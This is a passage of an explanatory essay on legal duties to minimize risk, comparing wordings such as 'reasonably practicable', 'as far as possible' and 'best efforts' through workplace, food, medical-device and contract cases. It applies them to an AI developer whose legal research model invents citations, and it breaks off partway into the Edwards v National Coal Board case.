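# Duties to minimize risk in safety standards, and how to judge whether an AI developer has met one

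## Why safety rules ask for less risk rather than none

A duty to minimize risk requires a person or company to reduce a danger to some described extent, but not to zero. Such duties appear in workplace safety law, radiation protection, medical device regulation and commercial contracts, and lawmakers and AI companies have begun to write them for AI systems. The wording varies by field and includes "so far as is reasonably practicable", "as low as reasonably achievable" and "as far as possible". All of these wordings allow some danger to remain.

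When a lawyer asks a language model for precedents, the model sometimes produces a case that does not exist, complete with party names, a court and a year. Inventing a citation is a failure mode, one specified way in which a system goes wrong. The company that built the model can add safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or the harm of a failure. It might filter the training data, train the model to output "I know of no relevant case" rather than invent one, or check every citation against a database of judgments before the lawyer sees it. Some invented cases will probably still get through. The risk that remains after the safeguards are in place is the residual risk. The person or company that a rule binds is the duty holder.

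A legislator could write that this developer's model shall not invent citations. That would be a duty of result, which the developer breaks as soon as one invented citation appears, however hard it worked to prevent that. Or the legislator could write that the developer shall take proper measures against invented citations. That would be a duty of effort, and a judge applying it would look at what the developer did.

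A duty of result can allow some failures. It might permit no more than one invented case in 10,000 answers, and a developer that reaches that figure has complied and can stop there. A duty to minimize is closer to a duty of effort. If two developers' models fail equally often, one developer may have met the duty while the other has not, because the first has used every sensible safeguard and the second has left a cheap one unused. The failure rate is evidence of a developer's effort, but it isn't enough to establish whether the developer has complied.

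### Why not demand zero?

The simplest reason is that eliminating a risk usually means stopping the activity that creates it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists several fallacies about the British duty, including the belief that an employer who has complied will have no accidents. The guide tells staff to expect occasional harm even where the employer has done everything the law requires, since risk "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". The developer of the legal research model could also reach zero risk by withdrawing the model or blocking it from naming any case. Stopping is the right answer for some activities, but anyone who wants a ban should propose it openly and argue for it, because a safety rule that demands zero risk can amount to a ban that nobody has had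 to defend.

Removing one risk can also raise another. A model that declines every question it has the slightest doubt about will invent fewer cases, but it will also withhold correct answers, and some users will turn to something worse. Pesticide law has a much better documented example, discussed below.

Compliance with a zero rule is also impossible to prove. One failure is enough to prove a breach, but no finite test can show that the failure rate is zero. If the model invents a case once in 100,000 answers, a tester who asks it 1,000 questions will see no failure about 99 times in 100. In practice, "zero" comes to mean "none that current tests can find", so the standard changes whenever the tests improve, even if the product stays the same.

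These reasons are strong, but they have not stopped legislatures from demanding zero, and sometimes courts have held duty holders to it.

### The grinding wheel

Britain's Factories Act 1937 required that every dangerous part of any machinery "shall be securely fenced", unless its position or construction made it just as safe without a fence. A maintenance fitter named Frost was grinding metal on a wheel. A hood covered the upper part of the wheel, but his thumb touched the exposed part. According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), the factory argued that the Act required only as much fencing as would leave the wheel usable. Frost replied that the duty was absolute.

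In *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for Frost. It enforced the safety duty even though compliance would make the grinding wheel unusable, since a worker cannot grind metal on a wheel that the metal cannot reach. The headnote of the official law report describes this consequence as "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable".

Even this absolute duty applied only to dangerous parts, and deciding which parts were dangerous took judgment. According to a digest of the case, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, a part was dangerous if people could reasonably anticipate danger from using it without protection, and a single past accident did not prove that a part was dangerous. The employer also could not assume that every worker was skilled and always careful. The court therefore considered what was reasonable when deciding whether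 the rule applied, but once the rule applied, neither cost nor usefulness counted.

Parliament re-enacted the fencing rule in 1961. Regulations made in 1998 have largely replaced it, and LawTeacher notes that the new standard differs in some respects from the old absolute duty.

### The Delaney Clause

The American example lasted longer and had stranger effects. In 1958 Congress passed a law on food additives that included the Delaney Clause, championed by James Delaney, a congressman from New York. The clause barred regulators from treating an additive as safe once tests had shown that it caused cancer in people or animals. The main reason for it was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had decided to allow small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney wanted the door to such decisions "slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that they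 could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen, so zero was a sensible choice given what was known.

The clause later became stricter, though nobody had amended it, because of two developments that Cross (1997) describes in *The Consequences of Consensus*. Laboratories began to feed animals the highest dose they could tolerate, and at such doses many substances turned out to have the potential to cause cancer. Chemists also learned to detect extremely small amounts of these substances. Legislators had aimed at significant exposure to a few very hazardous substances, but the clause now covered minuscule exposure to a broad range of chemicals, many of them perhaps harmless at that level.

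The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for pesticide residues on raw crops by weighing costs against benefits. A residue that carried over into processed food was lawful if it stayed within the raw-crop limit. If processing concentrated the residue above that limit, it counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. For consistency, the EPA also refused to allow a pesticide on the raw crop if the clause ruled it out in processed food.

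In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences showed how this could raise the risk of cancer. Its example, which Cross quotes, involves two pesticides that work about equally well on apples. Pesticide X is the stronger carcinogen, but only pesticide Y concentrates in apple products, and only slightly. The clause could force the EPA to ban Y, farmers would switch to X, and human cancer risk "would rise, not fall". The example is hypothetical, but the Academy also did the calculation for real pesticides. It found that a single standard of negligible risk, applied to both raw and processed food, would reduce the overall risk from many of them more than the existing system did.

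The EPA tried to interpret the law as allowing some risk. In 1988 it announced that it would tolerate residues whose cancer risk was *de minimis*, or too small to matter legally, and set the limit at one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. Opponents sued after the agency used this standard to keep its permissions in force for four pesticides it had just listed as carcinogens: benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin.

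In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the EPA's order because it found the clause's language "clear and mandatory". The EPA could use scientific judgment to decide whether a substance induced cancer, but once it found that one did, it had no discretion, however small the amount or the risk. The court noted that the government had read the clause literally for thirty years and that Congress had re-enacted it without correcting that reading. The court did not defend the clause as good policy, and even cited a scholar who thought it both unambiguous and unwise. It responded to the argument that an exception would make the system more sensible by saying that any change was "for Congress to direct".

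One witness told Congress that, because of the ruling, potato growers stood to lose the two fungicides that controlled the blight behind the Irish famine. The EPA moved slowly. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that the EPA had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits named in the case but had not yet revoked the matching raw-crop limits, although its own policy required it to.

In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, with no votes against it in the House. The act removed all pesticide residues from the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. It instead required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food, with an additional tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The legislative report that accompanied the act put the cancer limit at a lifetime risk of one in a million, which the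 court had not let the EPA adopt by itself.

Turner (1998) explains in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* that the Delaney clause still applies to ordinary food additives, colourings and drugs given to farm animals, despite newspaper reports that Congress had repealed it. Turner adds that the clause had never barred every trace of a carcinogenic pesticide, because residues within the raw-crop limit had always been lawful.

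The clause still binds. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its permission for Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and frostings, because two studies had found cancer in male rats at high doses. The agency said in the same notice that the dye causes cancer in those rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the available science did not support claims of a risk to people. In November 2026 it applied the clause again, to methylene chloride in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*.

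The clause had defenders, and they had a point. One campaign group that opposed the 1996 act said that "No Cancer" made a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". The slogan reflects a serious argument about who decides. Turner separates how much risk to allow from whether legislators or regulators should set the level, and a zero rule leaves the second decision to legislators. A zero rule also makes enforcement simple. The people who petitioned against Red No. 3 only had to show that the dye caused cancer in an animal, without winning an argument about doses, costs or what the industry could reasonably do. Any duty to minimize gives up that simplicity, so it is much harder for outsiders to enforce.

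### Europe's challenge to the qualified duty

The most direct legal challenge to a duty to minimize came from the European Commission, which can sue member states that fail to carry out European law. A 1989 workplace safety directive requires employers to keep their workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes nearly the same duty but adds "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets an employer refuse a measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission argued that this qualification made the British duty weaker than the European one.

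In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted that employers need not provide a risk-free workplace, and that an employer might assess a risk as too small to need any preventive measure. But it insisted that the employer stay responsible if an accident then happened, except in unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances of the kind the directive lists. It also objected to weighing cost at all, because the directive's preamble says that worker safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations".

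The United Kingdom answered that the directive created no "duty of result". It argued that employers owed a general duty to provide a safe workplace, that the directive's more detailed articles defined that duty, and that each country could choose its own form of liability. It added that the British defence was narrow, because the employer had to prove the gross disproportion and could not use its own finances as an excuse.

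The court dismissed the action because the Commission had not proved an infringement. In this kind of action, the Commission has to do so without relying on presumptions. The court held that the directive lays down a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so the Commission had not shown that Britain had to make employers liable without fault. It also held that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty required, apart from questions of liability and the directive's more specific articles.

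That is narrower than a finding that "reasonably practicable" satisfies European law. The phrase survived because the challenger failed to make its case, which is a more exact account than the one Britain's regulator gave the same day in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), that the court had "upheld" it. In *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, Stewart (2007) complains of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity" but reads it as recognising a "means-obligation" and no "result-obligation", meaning a duty of effort and not of result. That seems a fair reading of the first step, where the court looked to the directive's specific preventive measures for the content of the duty. Stewart also thinks the judgment left open how courts should read similar qualifications in Britain's other safety regulations, and he doubts that the dispute mattered much in practice,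 because employers prosecuted under the 1974 act hardly ever succeed with the defence.

The Commission lost, but its argument usefully separates whether a risk may remain from who pays when it does harm. A legislature could allow the developer of the legal research model to release it with some invented citations still occurring, and also require the developer to compensate every lawyer whom a false case misleads. The first rule would impose a duty of effort, while the second would impose liability for the result. The reasons against demanding zero risk are not reasons against the second rule, so a developer that has met its duty to minimize risk may still owe its users compensation.

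### What the duty allows

A duty to minimize risk therefore allows a developer to release a model that it knows will sometimes invent a case. Knowing about the failure is not itself a breach. If anything, a developer that has never measured the failure is in a worse position, because it cannot justify a residual risk it has not examined.

Safety rules allow some failures to remain, but the duty holder must be able to show why they remain. Under the British duty, HSE says, inspectors presume that the employer will adopt a further measure unless the employer shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. A large improvement is therefore not enough by itself. A developer that has cut invented citations by 90 percent still has to explain why it did not add a database check, what that check would have cost and how many of the remaining failures it would have caught.

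Duty holders who are allowed to leave a failure in place should still keep it under review. The British regulator, HSE, rejects the idea that employers must raise their standards continually, and it accepts that upgrading old equipment to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. But duty holders should review from time to time what new controls exist, and they should strengthen their controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly worse than people believed. Evidence that it is significantly less serious can justify relaxing them. The European directive goes further and requires employers to "aim to improve existing situations".

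A justification for residual risk can therefore go out of date. Suppose the developer rejected the database check in spring because it made every answer too slow. If a fast check comes on the market by autumn, that reason no longer holds and the developer has to reconsider. It also has to reconsider if users' complaints suggest that the model invents cases three times as often as the pre-release tests indicated, even if the model and the available safeguards have not changed.

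## What different wordings require, from "eliminate" to "best efforts"

Whether the developer of the legal research model has to add the database check depends first on the words of the rule that binds it. "As far as possible", "to the extent feasible" and "best efforts" sound much alike, but a developer that stops at the same point under each may comply with one and breach another. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

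- Does cost count as a reason to stop, and how heavily?
- Is there a fixed ceiling, meaning a level that the duty holder may not exceed however hard it has tried?
- What is the comparison: what is possible, what others in the field do, or what is reasonable?
- Who has to prove what?

Few texts answer all four. Courts and regulators have supplied the missing answers, and not always the ones a dictionary would suggest.

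### Eliminate first, then minimise

Every Australian state except Victoria has adopted the same model workplace safety act. Section 17, in the version in Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012*, requires a duty holder "to eliminate risks to health and safety, so far as is reasonably practicable". If eliminating a risk is not reasonably practicable, the duty holder must minimise it so far as is reasonably practicable.

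A developer under such a duty would first have to ask whether it could make invented citations impossible, for instance by allowing the model to cite only cases it selects from a database of judgments. It could settle for making invented citations rarer only if preventing them entirely was not reasonably practicable.

Under section 18, what is "reasonably practicable" depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what the duty holder knows or ought to know about the risk and the remedies, and which remedies are available and suitable. The duty holder considers cost last and asks whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk", a test that goes back to the English case of Edwards v National Coal Board. *How to Determine What Is Reasonably Practicable* (2013), a guide from Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, says the duty holder must follow this order and describes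 "a clear presumption in favour of safety ahead of cost". Under the guide, equipment is available if someone sells it on the open market or could manufacture it, and a measure is suitable if it works, is practical in the circumstances and does not introduce new and higher risks.

The duty holder's own finances don't count. Safe Work Australia's *The Meaning of 'Reasonably Practicable'* advises a business that cannot afford a proportionate control to stay out of the activity. It also says that regulators may reasonably expect a business to stop if a significant risk of serious injury remains after it has considered every affordable control. Section 17 sets no fixed limit on risk, but that advice comes close to setting one.

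The same document gives an invented example. A company stamps metal parts on a press that could crush or amputate a worker's hand, and workers strain themselves changing its heavy dies. The company could fit guards to the old press, but it buys a more expensive machine that needs no manual die changes. The injuries are severe and fairly likely, so the extra cost is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate. If no suitable machine were on the market, guards and noise-reducing devices on the old press would satisfy the duty. What counts as minimising risk therefore depends on what is for sale, which matters a great deal in AI, where new safeguards appear every few months.

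A fatal accident on a chicken farm shows how much can depend on proof. In December 2005 an unlicensed forklift driver in Victoria was moving crates of live chickens when a stack fell and killed a truck driver, Mario Azzopardi. Baiada, a poultry processor, had hired one firm to catch the chickens and another to drive the truck. Victoria's own statute imposes nearly the same duty, to eliminate risks or else reduce them. Baiada argued that it had relied on experienced contractors, but a jury convicted it.

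In *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia quashed the company's conviction and ordered a new trial. Two of the three judges in the state's appeal court had thought the conviction should stand because the danger was obvious, the precautions were common sense, and safety instructions would have cost very little. But the trial judge had not told the jurors that the prosecution must prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that hiring apparently skilled contractors fell short of what was reasonably practicable. The High Court added that the duty does not demand "every possible step that could be taken". Showing only that a further step was possible and might have helped therefore does not prove a breach.

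A British employer would have faced the opposite rule. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, quoted in full in Rushton and Finch's *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018), requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. New South Wales also used to put that burden on employers, but its 2011 act moved it to the prosecution. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley called this change "dramatic" in *Employer duties framed in terms of reasonable practicability*. So although "reasonably practicable" means much the same in Sydney and London, the same evidence could lead to a conviction in London and an acquittal in Sydney.

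### As far as possible

European medical device law omits the word "reasonably". Directives from the 1990s required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" (AFAP). Manufacturers managed those risks by following an international standard, ISO 14971. An annex to the standard discussed reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets a manufacturer weigh cost, and the European Commission formally objected in November 2010.

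The European standards body CEN responded with a new edition, *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), which left the body of the standard unchanged and added annexes listing seven points on which it fell short of the directives. According to the annexes, the directives require manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". Manufacturers also may not discard negligible risks or decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable before reducing risks. If the first safeguard brings a risk down to an acceptable level, the manufacturer must still apply the others unless they would not improve safety.

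Read literally, this means that a manufacturer has finished only when nothing else would help. Notified bodies, the firms that certify devices for the European market, said they could not work with such a rule. In the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), they and several industry associations asked where a manufacturer was supposed to stop, and warned that patients might lose access to affordable devices. They proposed that a manufacturer could stop, for example, when it had met a recognised safety standard for that kind of device, or when further measures would not improve safety.

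They also had an argument from the text, because the preamble to the main directive says that any reference to "minimizing" or "reducing" risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". That is hard to reconcile with a total ban on considering cost. It is also awkward for the Commission, which had relied on a preamble in its case against the United Kingdom to argue that employers could not weigh cost. But the Commission never accepted the consensus paper, so the paper is evidence only of how certifiers wanted to read the law.

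Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) report in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that advisers told some manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document rather than ignore cost. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible, and in practice that phrase seems to mean something like good current practice in the industry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a standard too strict to follow encourages people to fudge it. Their evidence for the hidden cost analyses is thin, mainly a trade magazine and consultants' websites, so it shows that the advice circulated but not how many firms took it. Still, it is plausible that when a rule forbids a reason people will use anyway, such as cost, inspectors are less likely to see that reason written down.

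Under the European Union's current law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), reducing risks as far as possible means doing so "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". ISO's guidance, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino report it, gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering the power would make the unit safer, but below a certain level it no longer works, so the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power that far.

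The definition does not mention money. Read literally, it lets a manufacturer refuse a safeguard that makes the device treat patients less well, but not one that only makes the device more expensive to build. ISO's guidance allows a narrow exception, because a safeguard could make a device so expensive that patients cannot get it, and the benefit is then lost. The guidance also warns manufacturers not to use economic practicability to justify unnecessary risk. Even after a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible, the regulation separately requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. If they are not, the device cannot go on sale.

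The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 removed the annex that had caused much of the trouble, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. The law may change again, since the Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules in December 2025 and the proposal was still going through the European Parliament in March 2026 (EPRS, *Medical devices*, 2026).

If this wording governed the legal research model, the developer could refuse to make the model decline every question it was slightly uncertain about, because lawyers would lose too many correct answers. It would be much harder for the developer to reject the database check as too expensive.

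### To the extent feasible

Section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places a duty to minimize risk on the regulator. When the Secretary of Labor sets a limit for a toxic substance, the limit must be the one "which most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee suffers material harm to health (*American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan*, 1981). The regulator, rather than each employer, works out how far to reduce the risk, and employers then have to meet a fixed limit. The US Supreme Court ruled on this provision in 1980 and 1981, but decided what "feasible" means only in the second case, *Donovan*.

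The first case, in 1980, concerned benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. A federal appeals court struck down the new limit. The opinion on FindLaw quotes that court's view that the act gave OSHA no power to pursue "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs".

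The Supreme Court agreed with the result. Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980) describes the case for harm at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best", though sufficient to support the old limit, and reports that the court found no direct evidence to justify the new one. The leading opinion, which four of the nine justices supported in whole or in part, held that OSHA must first show that a significant risk exists. As rough markers, Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

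The second case, a year later, was about cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease in textile workers. The manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show that the costs of its limit were reasonably related to the benefits. The court disagreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and favoured workers' health. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the court reasoned that Congress had clearly asked for cost-benefit analysis in other statutes and would have done so here if it had wanted one.

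Cost still mattered in one way, because a limit that would wreck the industry is not feasible. OSHA had found that some marginal firms might close but the industry as a whole would survive, and the court accepted that finding.

Together, the two decisions mean that OSHA cannot act under this provision unless a risk is significant, but must then keep tightening the standard until the industry could not bear more, even if the last improvements cost far more than they are worth. This is stricter than ALARP for a rich industry, because ALARP treats gross disproportion between cost and benefit as a reason to stop. It might be more lenient for a poor industry with a serious hazard, because neither the British nor the Australian duty lets a business plead that it cannot pay.

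The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, had held since 1976 that OSHA's rules on "feasible" controls required weighing costs against benefits. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC had to address the Supreme Court's newer reading, under which "feasible" in the act ruled out such weighing. An employer that had read the word carefully and looked up OSHRC's interpretation would still have been wrong about how the Supreme Court would read it.

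### Best available technology

Pollution law often compares a plant with the best equipment in its field. The European Union's 2010 directive on industrial emissions uses the phrase "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry use it under economically and technically viable conditions, taking costs and advantages into account.

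Cost therefore counts, but it is mostly considered for the industry as a whole. Officials, companies and environmental groups meet to work out what the best techniques achieve, and the Commission publishes the results as ranges of emissions. The local authority uses those ranges to set limits in each plant's permit. An operator can ask for a looser limit if its location or the technical characteristics of its plant would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit. Otherwise it must meet the limit, and showing that it tried hard does not excuse a failure to do so.

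In the United States, the Clean Water Act requires power stations' cooling-water intakes, which kill fish and other aquatic life, to reflect "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The EPA declined to require existing plants to use the most protective option, closed-cycle cooling, which reuses water. It estimated that closed-cycle cooling would reduce the deaths by up to 98 percent but cost about nine times as much as its own rule, which would reduce some of the harm by 80 to 95 percent.

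In Entergy v. Riverkeeper (2009) the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's use of cost-benefit analysis. It reasoned that the "best" technology can be the one that produces a benefit most efficiently, and that the agency was free to use cost-benefit analysis because the statute did not mention it. In the cotton dust case, a similar omission had been one reason the manufacturers could not insist on such analysis. The court relied on differences between the statutes, but few people could have predicted both results from the wording alone.

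### All measures necessary

British rules on major industrial hazards sound absolute. They cover sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, and they stem partly from the inquiry into the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough, which killed 28 workers. The current regulations, from 2015, require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to reduce the harm if one happens. A new reader could reasonably take this to mean that any major accident proves a breach, because the operator must have left out a measure necessary to prevent it.

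Rushton and Finch report that the British regulator, HSE, draws no distinction between "all measures necessary", "so far as is reasonably practicable" and ALARP, and applies the same tests to all of them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for an earlier version of the regulations and since withdrawn, set out the same view. An operator can therefore refuse a measure that would prevent an accident if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

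The regulations add that the operator must "demonstrate to the competent authority" that it has taken the measures, so it has to make its case to the regulator even if there has been no accident or prosecution. Rushton and Finch, consultants to such operators, describe this as asking companies to "get their defence in first". In the simplest demonstration, the operator claims that recognised good practice covers the whole activity and that it follows that practice. If good practice covers only part of the activity, the operator has to look for further measures and either adopt them or explain why not.

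### Promises to try

Companies put similar duties into contracts when one side cannot guarantee a result. The usual phrases are "best efforts" in America and "best endeavours" in England, with variants such as "all reasonable endeavours" and "commercially reasonable efforts". Lawyers often rank them by strength. In Rhodia v Huntsman (2007), for instance, an English judge thought that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, while "all reasonable endeavours" requires it to take every reasonable course.

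The leading American case on best efforts involved Falstaff, a brewer that bought the Ballantine brand in 1972 for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel it sold over six years. The seller's income depended on volume, so Falstaff promised to use its best efforts "to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". Ballantine lost about $22 million in a little over three years. A new owner, Paul Kalmanovitz, took control of Falstaff in 1975 and cut Ballantine's advertising budget from $1 million a year to $115,000. He also closed most of its distribution centres. Falstaff recovered financially while Ballantine's sales collapsed.

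In Bloor v. Falstaff (1979), a federal appeals court held that Falstaff had broken its promise. The company did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but it could not pursue its own profit without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales. The decisive evidence was that management did not seem to care about those sales. Once the seller's trustee had shown this indifference, Falstaff had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. The trustee did not have to identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. To estimate the lost royalties, the trial judge had compared Ballantine with two rival beers, Schaefer and Rheingold.

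In 2005 Blackpool Airport, in the north of England, signed a fifteen-year contract with the airline Jet2.com. The airport agreed to use its best endeavours to promote Jet2's low-cost services and all reasonable endeavours to provide a cost base that would support low fares. The contract did not mention opening hours. For about four years the airport handled Jet2's early and late flights outside its normal hours, at a loss. In October 2010 it gave the airline about a week's notice that it would stop handling them.

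The Court of Appeal ruled for Jet2 in 2012, two to one. Both sides accepted that "best endeavours" and "all reasonable endeavours" meant the same thing. The majority reasoned that a low-cost airline needs to fly early and late, that both parties knew this when they signed, and that a promise to promote the airline's services meant little if the airport could shut in the evening. Losing money did not by itself excuse the airport. Lord Justice Moore-Bick suggested that the airport might not have had to keep losing money if it became clear that Jet2 could never run the services profitably. Lord Justice Lewison dissented because he thought the promise was too vague to settle the opening hours, which the contract did not specify.

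A duty to try can also require a company to work towards a result it no longer wants. In 2015 Energy Transfer, an American pipeline company, agreed to take over its rival Williams in a deal that included about $6 billion in cash. Energy prices then fell sharply, and Energy Transfer regretted the deal. The deal could not close unless Energy Transfer's tax lawyers, Latham & Watkins, gave an opinion that a key step should be tax-free. Energy Transfer had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to get that opinion, and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. Latham decided that it could not give the opinion, so the deal did not close.

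The trial judge in Delaware was suspicious of Energy Transfer's motives but found that Latham had reached its view honestly and independently. He also thought that Energy Transfer had kept its promise because it had done nothing to obstruct the opinion. In Williams v. Energy Transfer (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court said that this reading was too passive and that both phrases obliged the company to take all reasonable steps. If Williams proved a breach, Energy Transfer would have to prove that the breach had not materially contributed to the missing opinion. Energy Transfer still won, over the chief justice's dissent, because the majority was satisfied that better efforts would not have changed the lawyers' minds. The company had to pursue an opinion that would have forced it into a bad deal, but it was not liable for the lawyers' honest refusal to give one.

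AstraZeneca's contract to supply Covid-19 vaccine to the European Union required "best reasonable efforts" and, unusually, defined the phrase as the efforts that a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine to end a pandemic. The company delivered about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, when the European Commission had expected 120 million. The Commission sued in Brussels and asked for an urgent order.

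In June 2021 the judge provisionally found that AstraZeneca had probably broken its promise. The contract treated British factories as possible sources of doses for Europe, but the company had kept production at a plant in Oxford for the United Kingdom, which had its own contract. The judge did not accept the UK contract as an excuse, because AstraZeneca had assured the Commission that no other obligation would interfere. The judge ordered a further 50 million doses in three instalments by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for far more, and AstraZeneca said it would pass the required total by the end of June. The two sides settled that September, so no court gave a final ruling on what "best reasonable efforts" had required.

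### Does the wording predict the outcome?

Side by side, the wordings answer the four questions as follows.

| Wording | Does cost count? | Fixed ceiling? | Comparison | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eliminate", or else "minimise", so far as is reasonably practicable (Australia) | Yes, last, if grossly disproportionate | No, but the business may have to stop | What a reasonable duty holder could do | Prosecutor proves that more was reasonably practicable |
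| "So far as is reasonably practicable" (Britain) | Yes, if grossly disproportionate | Not in the words | What is reasonable | Employer proves that more was not reasonably practicable |
| "All measures necessary" (British major hazards) | Yes, because HSE reads it as ALARP | Not in the words | Good practice, then further reasonable measures | Operator demonstrates compliance to the regulator in advance |
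| "As far as possible" (EU medical devices) | Not on the plain words, unless it reduces the benefit to patients | No number, but the remaining risk must be acceptable | What is possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio | Manufacturer documents its case for certifiers |
| "To the extent feasible" (US toxic substances) | Only if the industry could not bear it | Yes, once OSHA sets a limit | What the industry can achieve | OSHA shows a significant risk and a feasible limit |
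| "Best available techniques" (EU emissions) | Yes, mostly for the industry as a whole | Yes, in the permit | The best techniques in the industry | Operator shows that it meets the limit or qualifies for an exception |
| "Best efforts", "all reasonable endeavours" (contracts) | Yes, but a loss alone may not excuse | Only if the contract sets one | What a reasonable promisor would do for the agreed aim | Claimant proves a breach, and the burden may then shift |

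The differences are largest for an expensive safeguard. Suppose the database check would cost the developer £3 million a year and prevent £1 million of harm to users. Under "as far as possible", the developer would probably have to add it, as long as the model remained just as useful. A regulator required to go as far as "feasible" would have to require the check if the harm was significant and the industry could pay. A regulator with the freedom the EPA had over cooling water could decide that the check was not worth the money. Under ALARP, the developer would have to add the check unless a cost of three times the benefit was grossly disproportionate.

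If the same check cost £50,000, every one of these wordings would probably require it. Many real disputes are closer to this case. Baiada could have given its contractors the instructions at almost no cost, and Falstaff lost because it had stopped considering Ballantine's sales at all. A weaker wording would probably do little to help a developer that never considered a cheap fix.

Courts and regulators also narrow the differences between phrases. HSE treats three phrases as equivalent, the parties in the Jet2 case agreed that two phrases meant the same thing, and the Delaware court read two phrases that the drafters had presumably chosen with care as imposing the same obligation. Identical or similar wording has also led to different results: "feasible" before and after 1981, silence about cost-benefit analysis in 1981 and 2009, and "reasonably practicable" in two countries that put the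 burden of proof on different parties. These are leading cases, which lawyers remember because the answer was in doubt, so they cannot show how often the wording settles an ordinary dispute. They suggest that a phrase's ordinary meaning is a poor guide to what it requires until one knows who will interpret it and who has the burden of proof.

Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by answering the four questions in the wording of the duty itself. Section 18 of the Australian act specifies when cost can be considered and how much weight it carries. AstraZeneca's contract specified the comparison, a company of similar size and resources in a pandemic, which gave the Brussels judge a definite standard to apply. A developer that promises only to use "best efforts to minimise invented citations" leaves all four questions unanswered.

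## How "as low as reasonably practicable" is worked out

Under ALARP, the test of gross disproportion determines when a duty holder may refuse a safety measure. The test comes from a 1949 judgment about a death in a coal mine. The mine's owner lost because it had never compared the cost of supporting the rock with the risk of leaving it unsupported.

### The rock fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell on him and killed him. The rock contained a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the surrounding rock. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it. The road was only 400 yards long, and supports already held up the sides along about half of it.

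The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. It excused a breach only if the owner proved that avoiding it was not "reasonably practicable". The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that it could not line every road in every mine in case one had a hidden defect. The claimant replied that the excuse did not cover an owner who had left the walls unsupported to save money.

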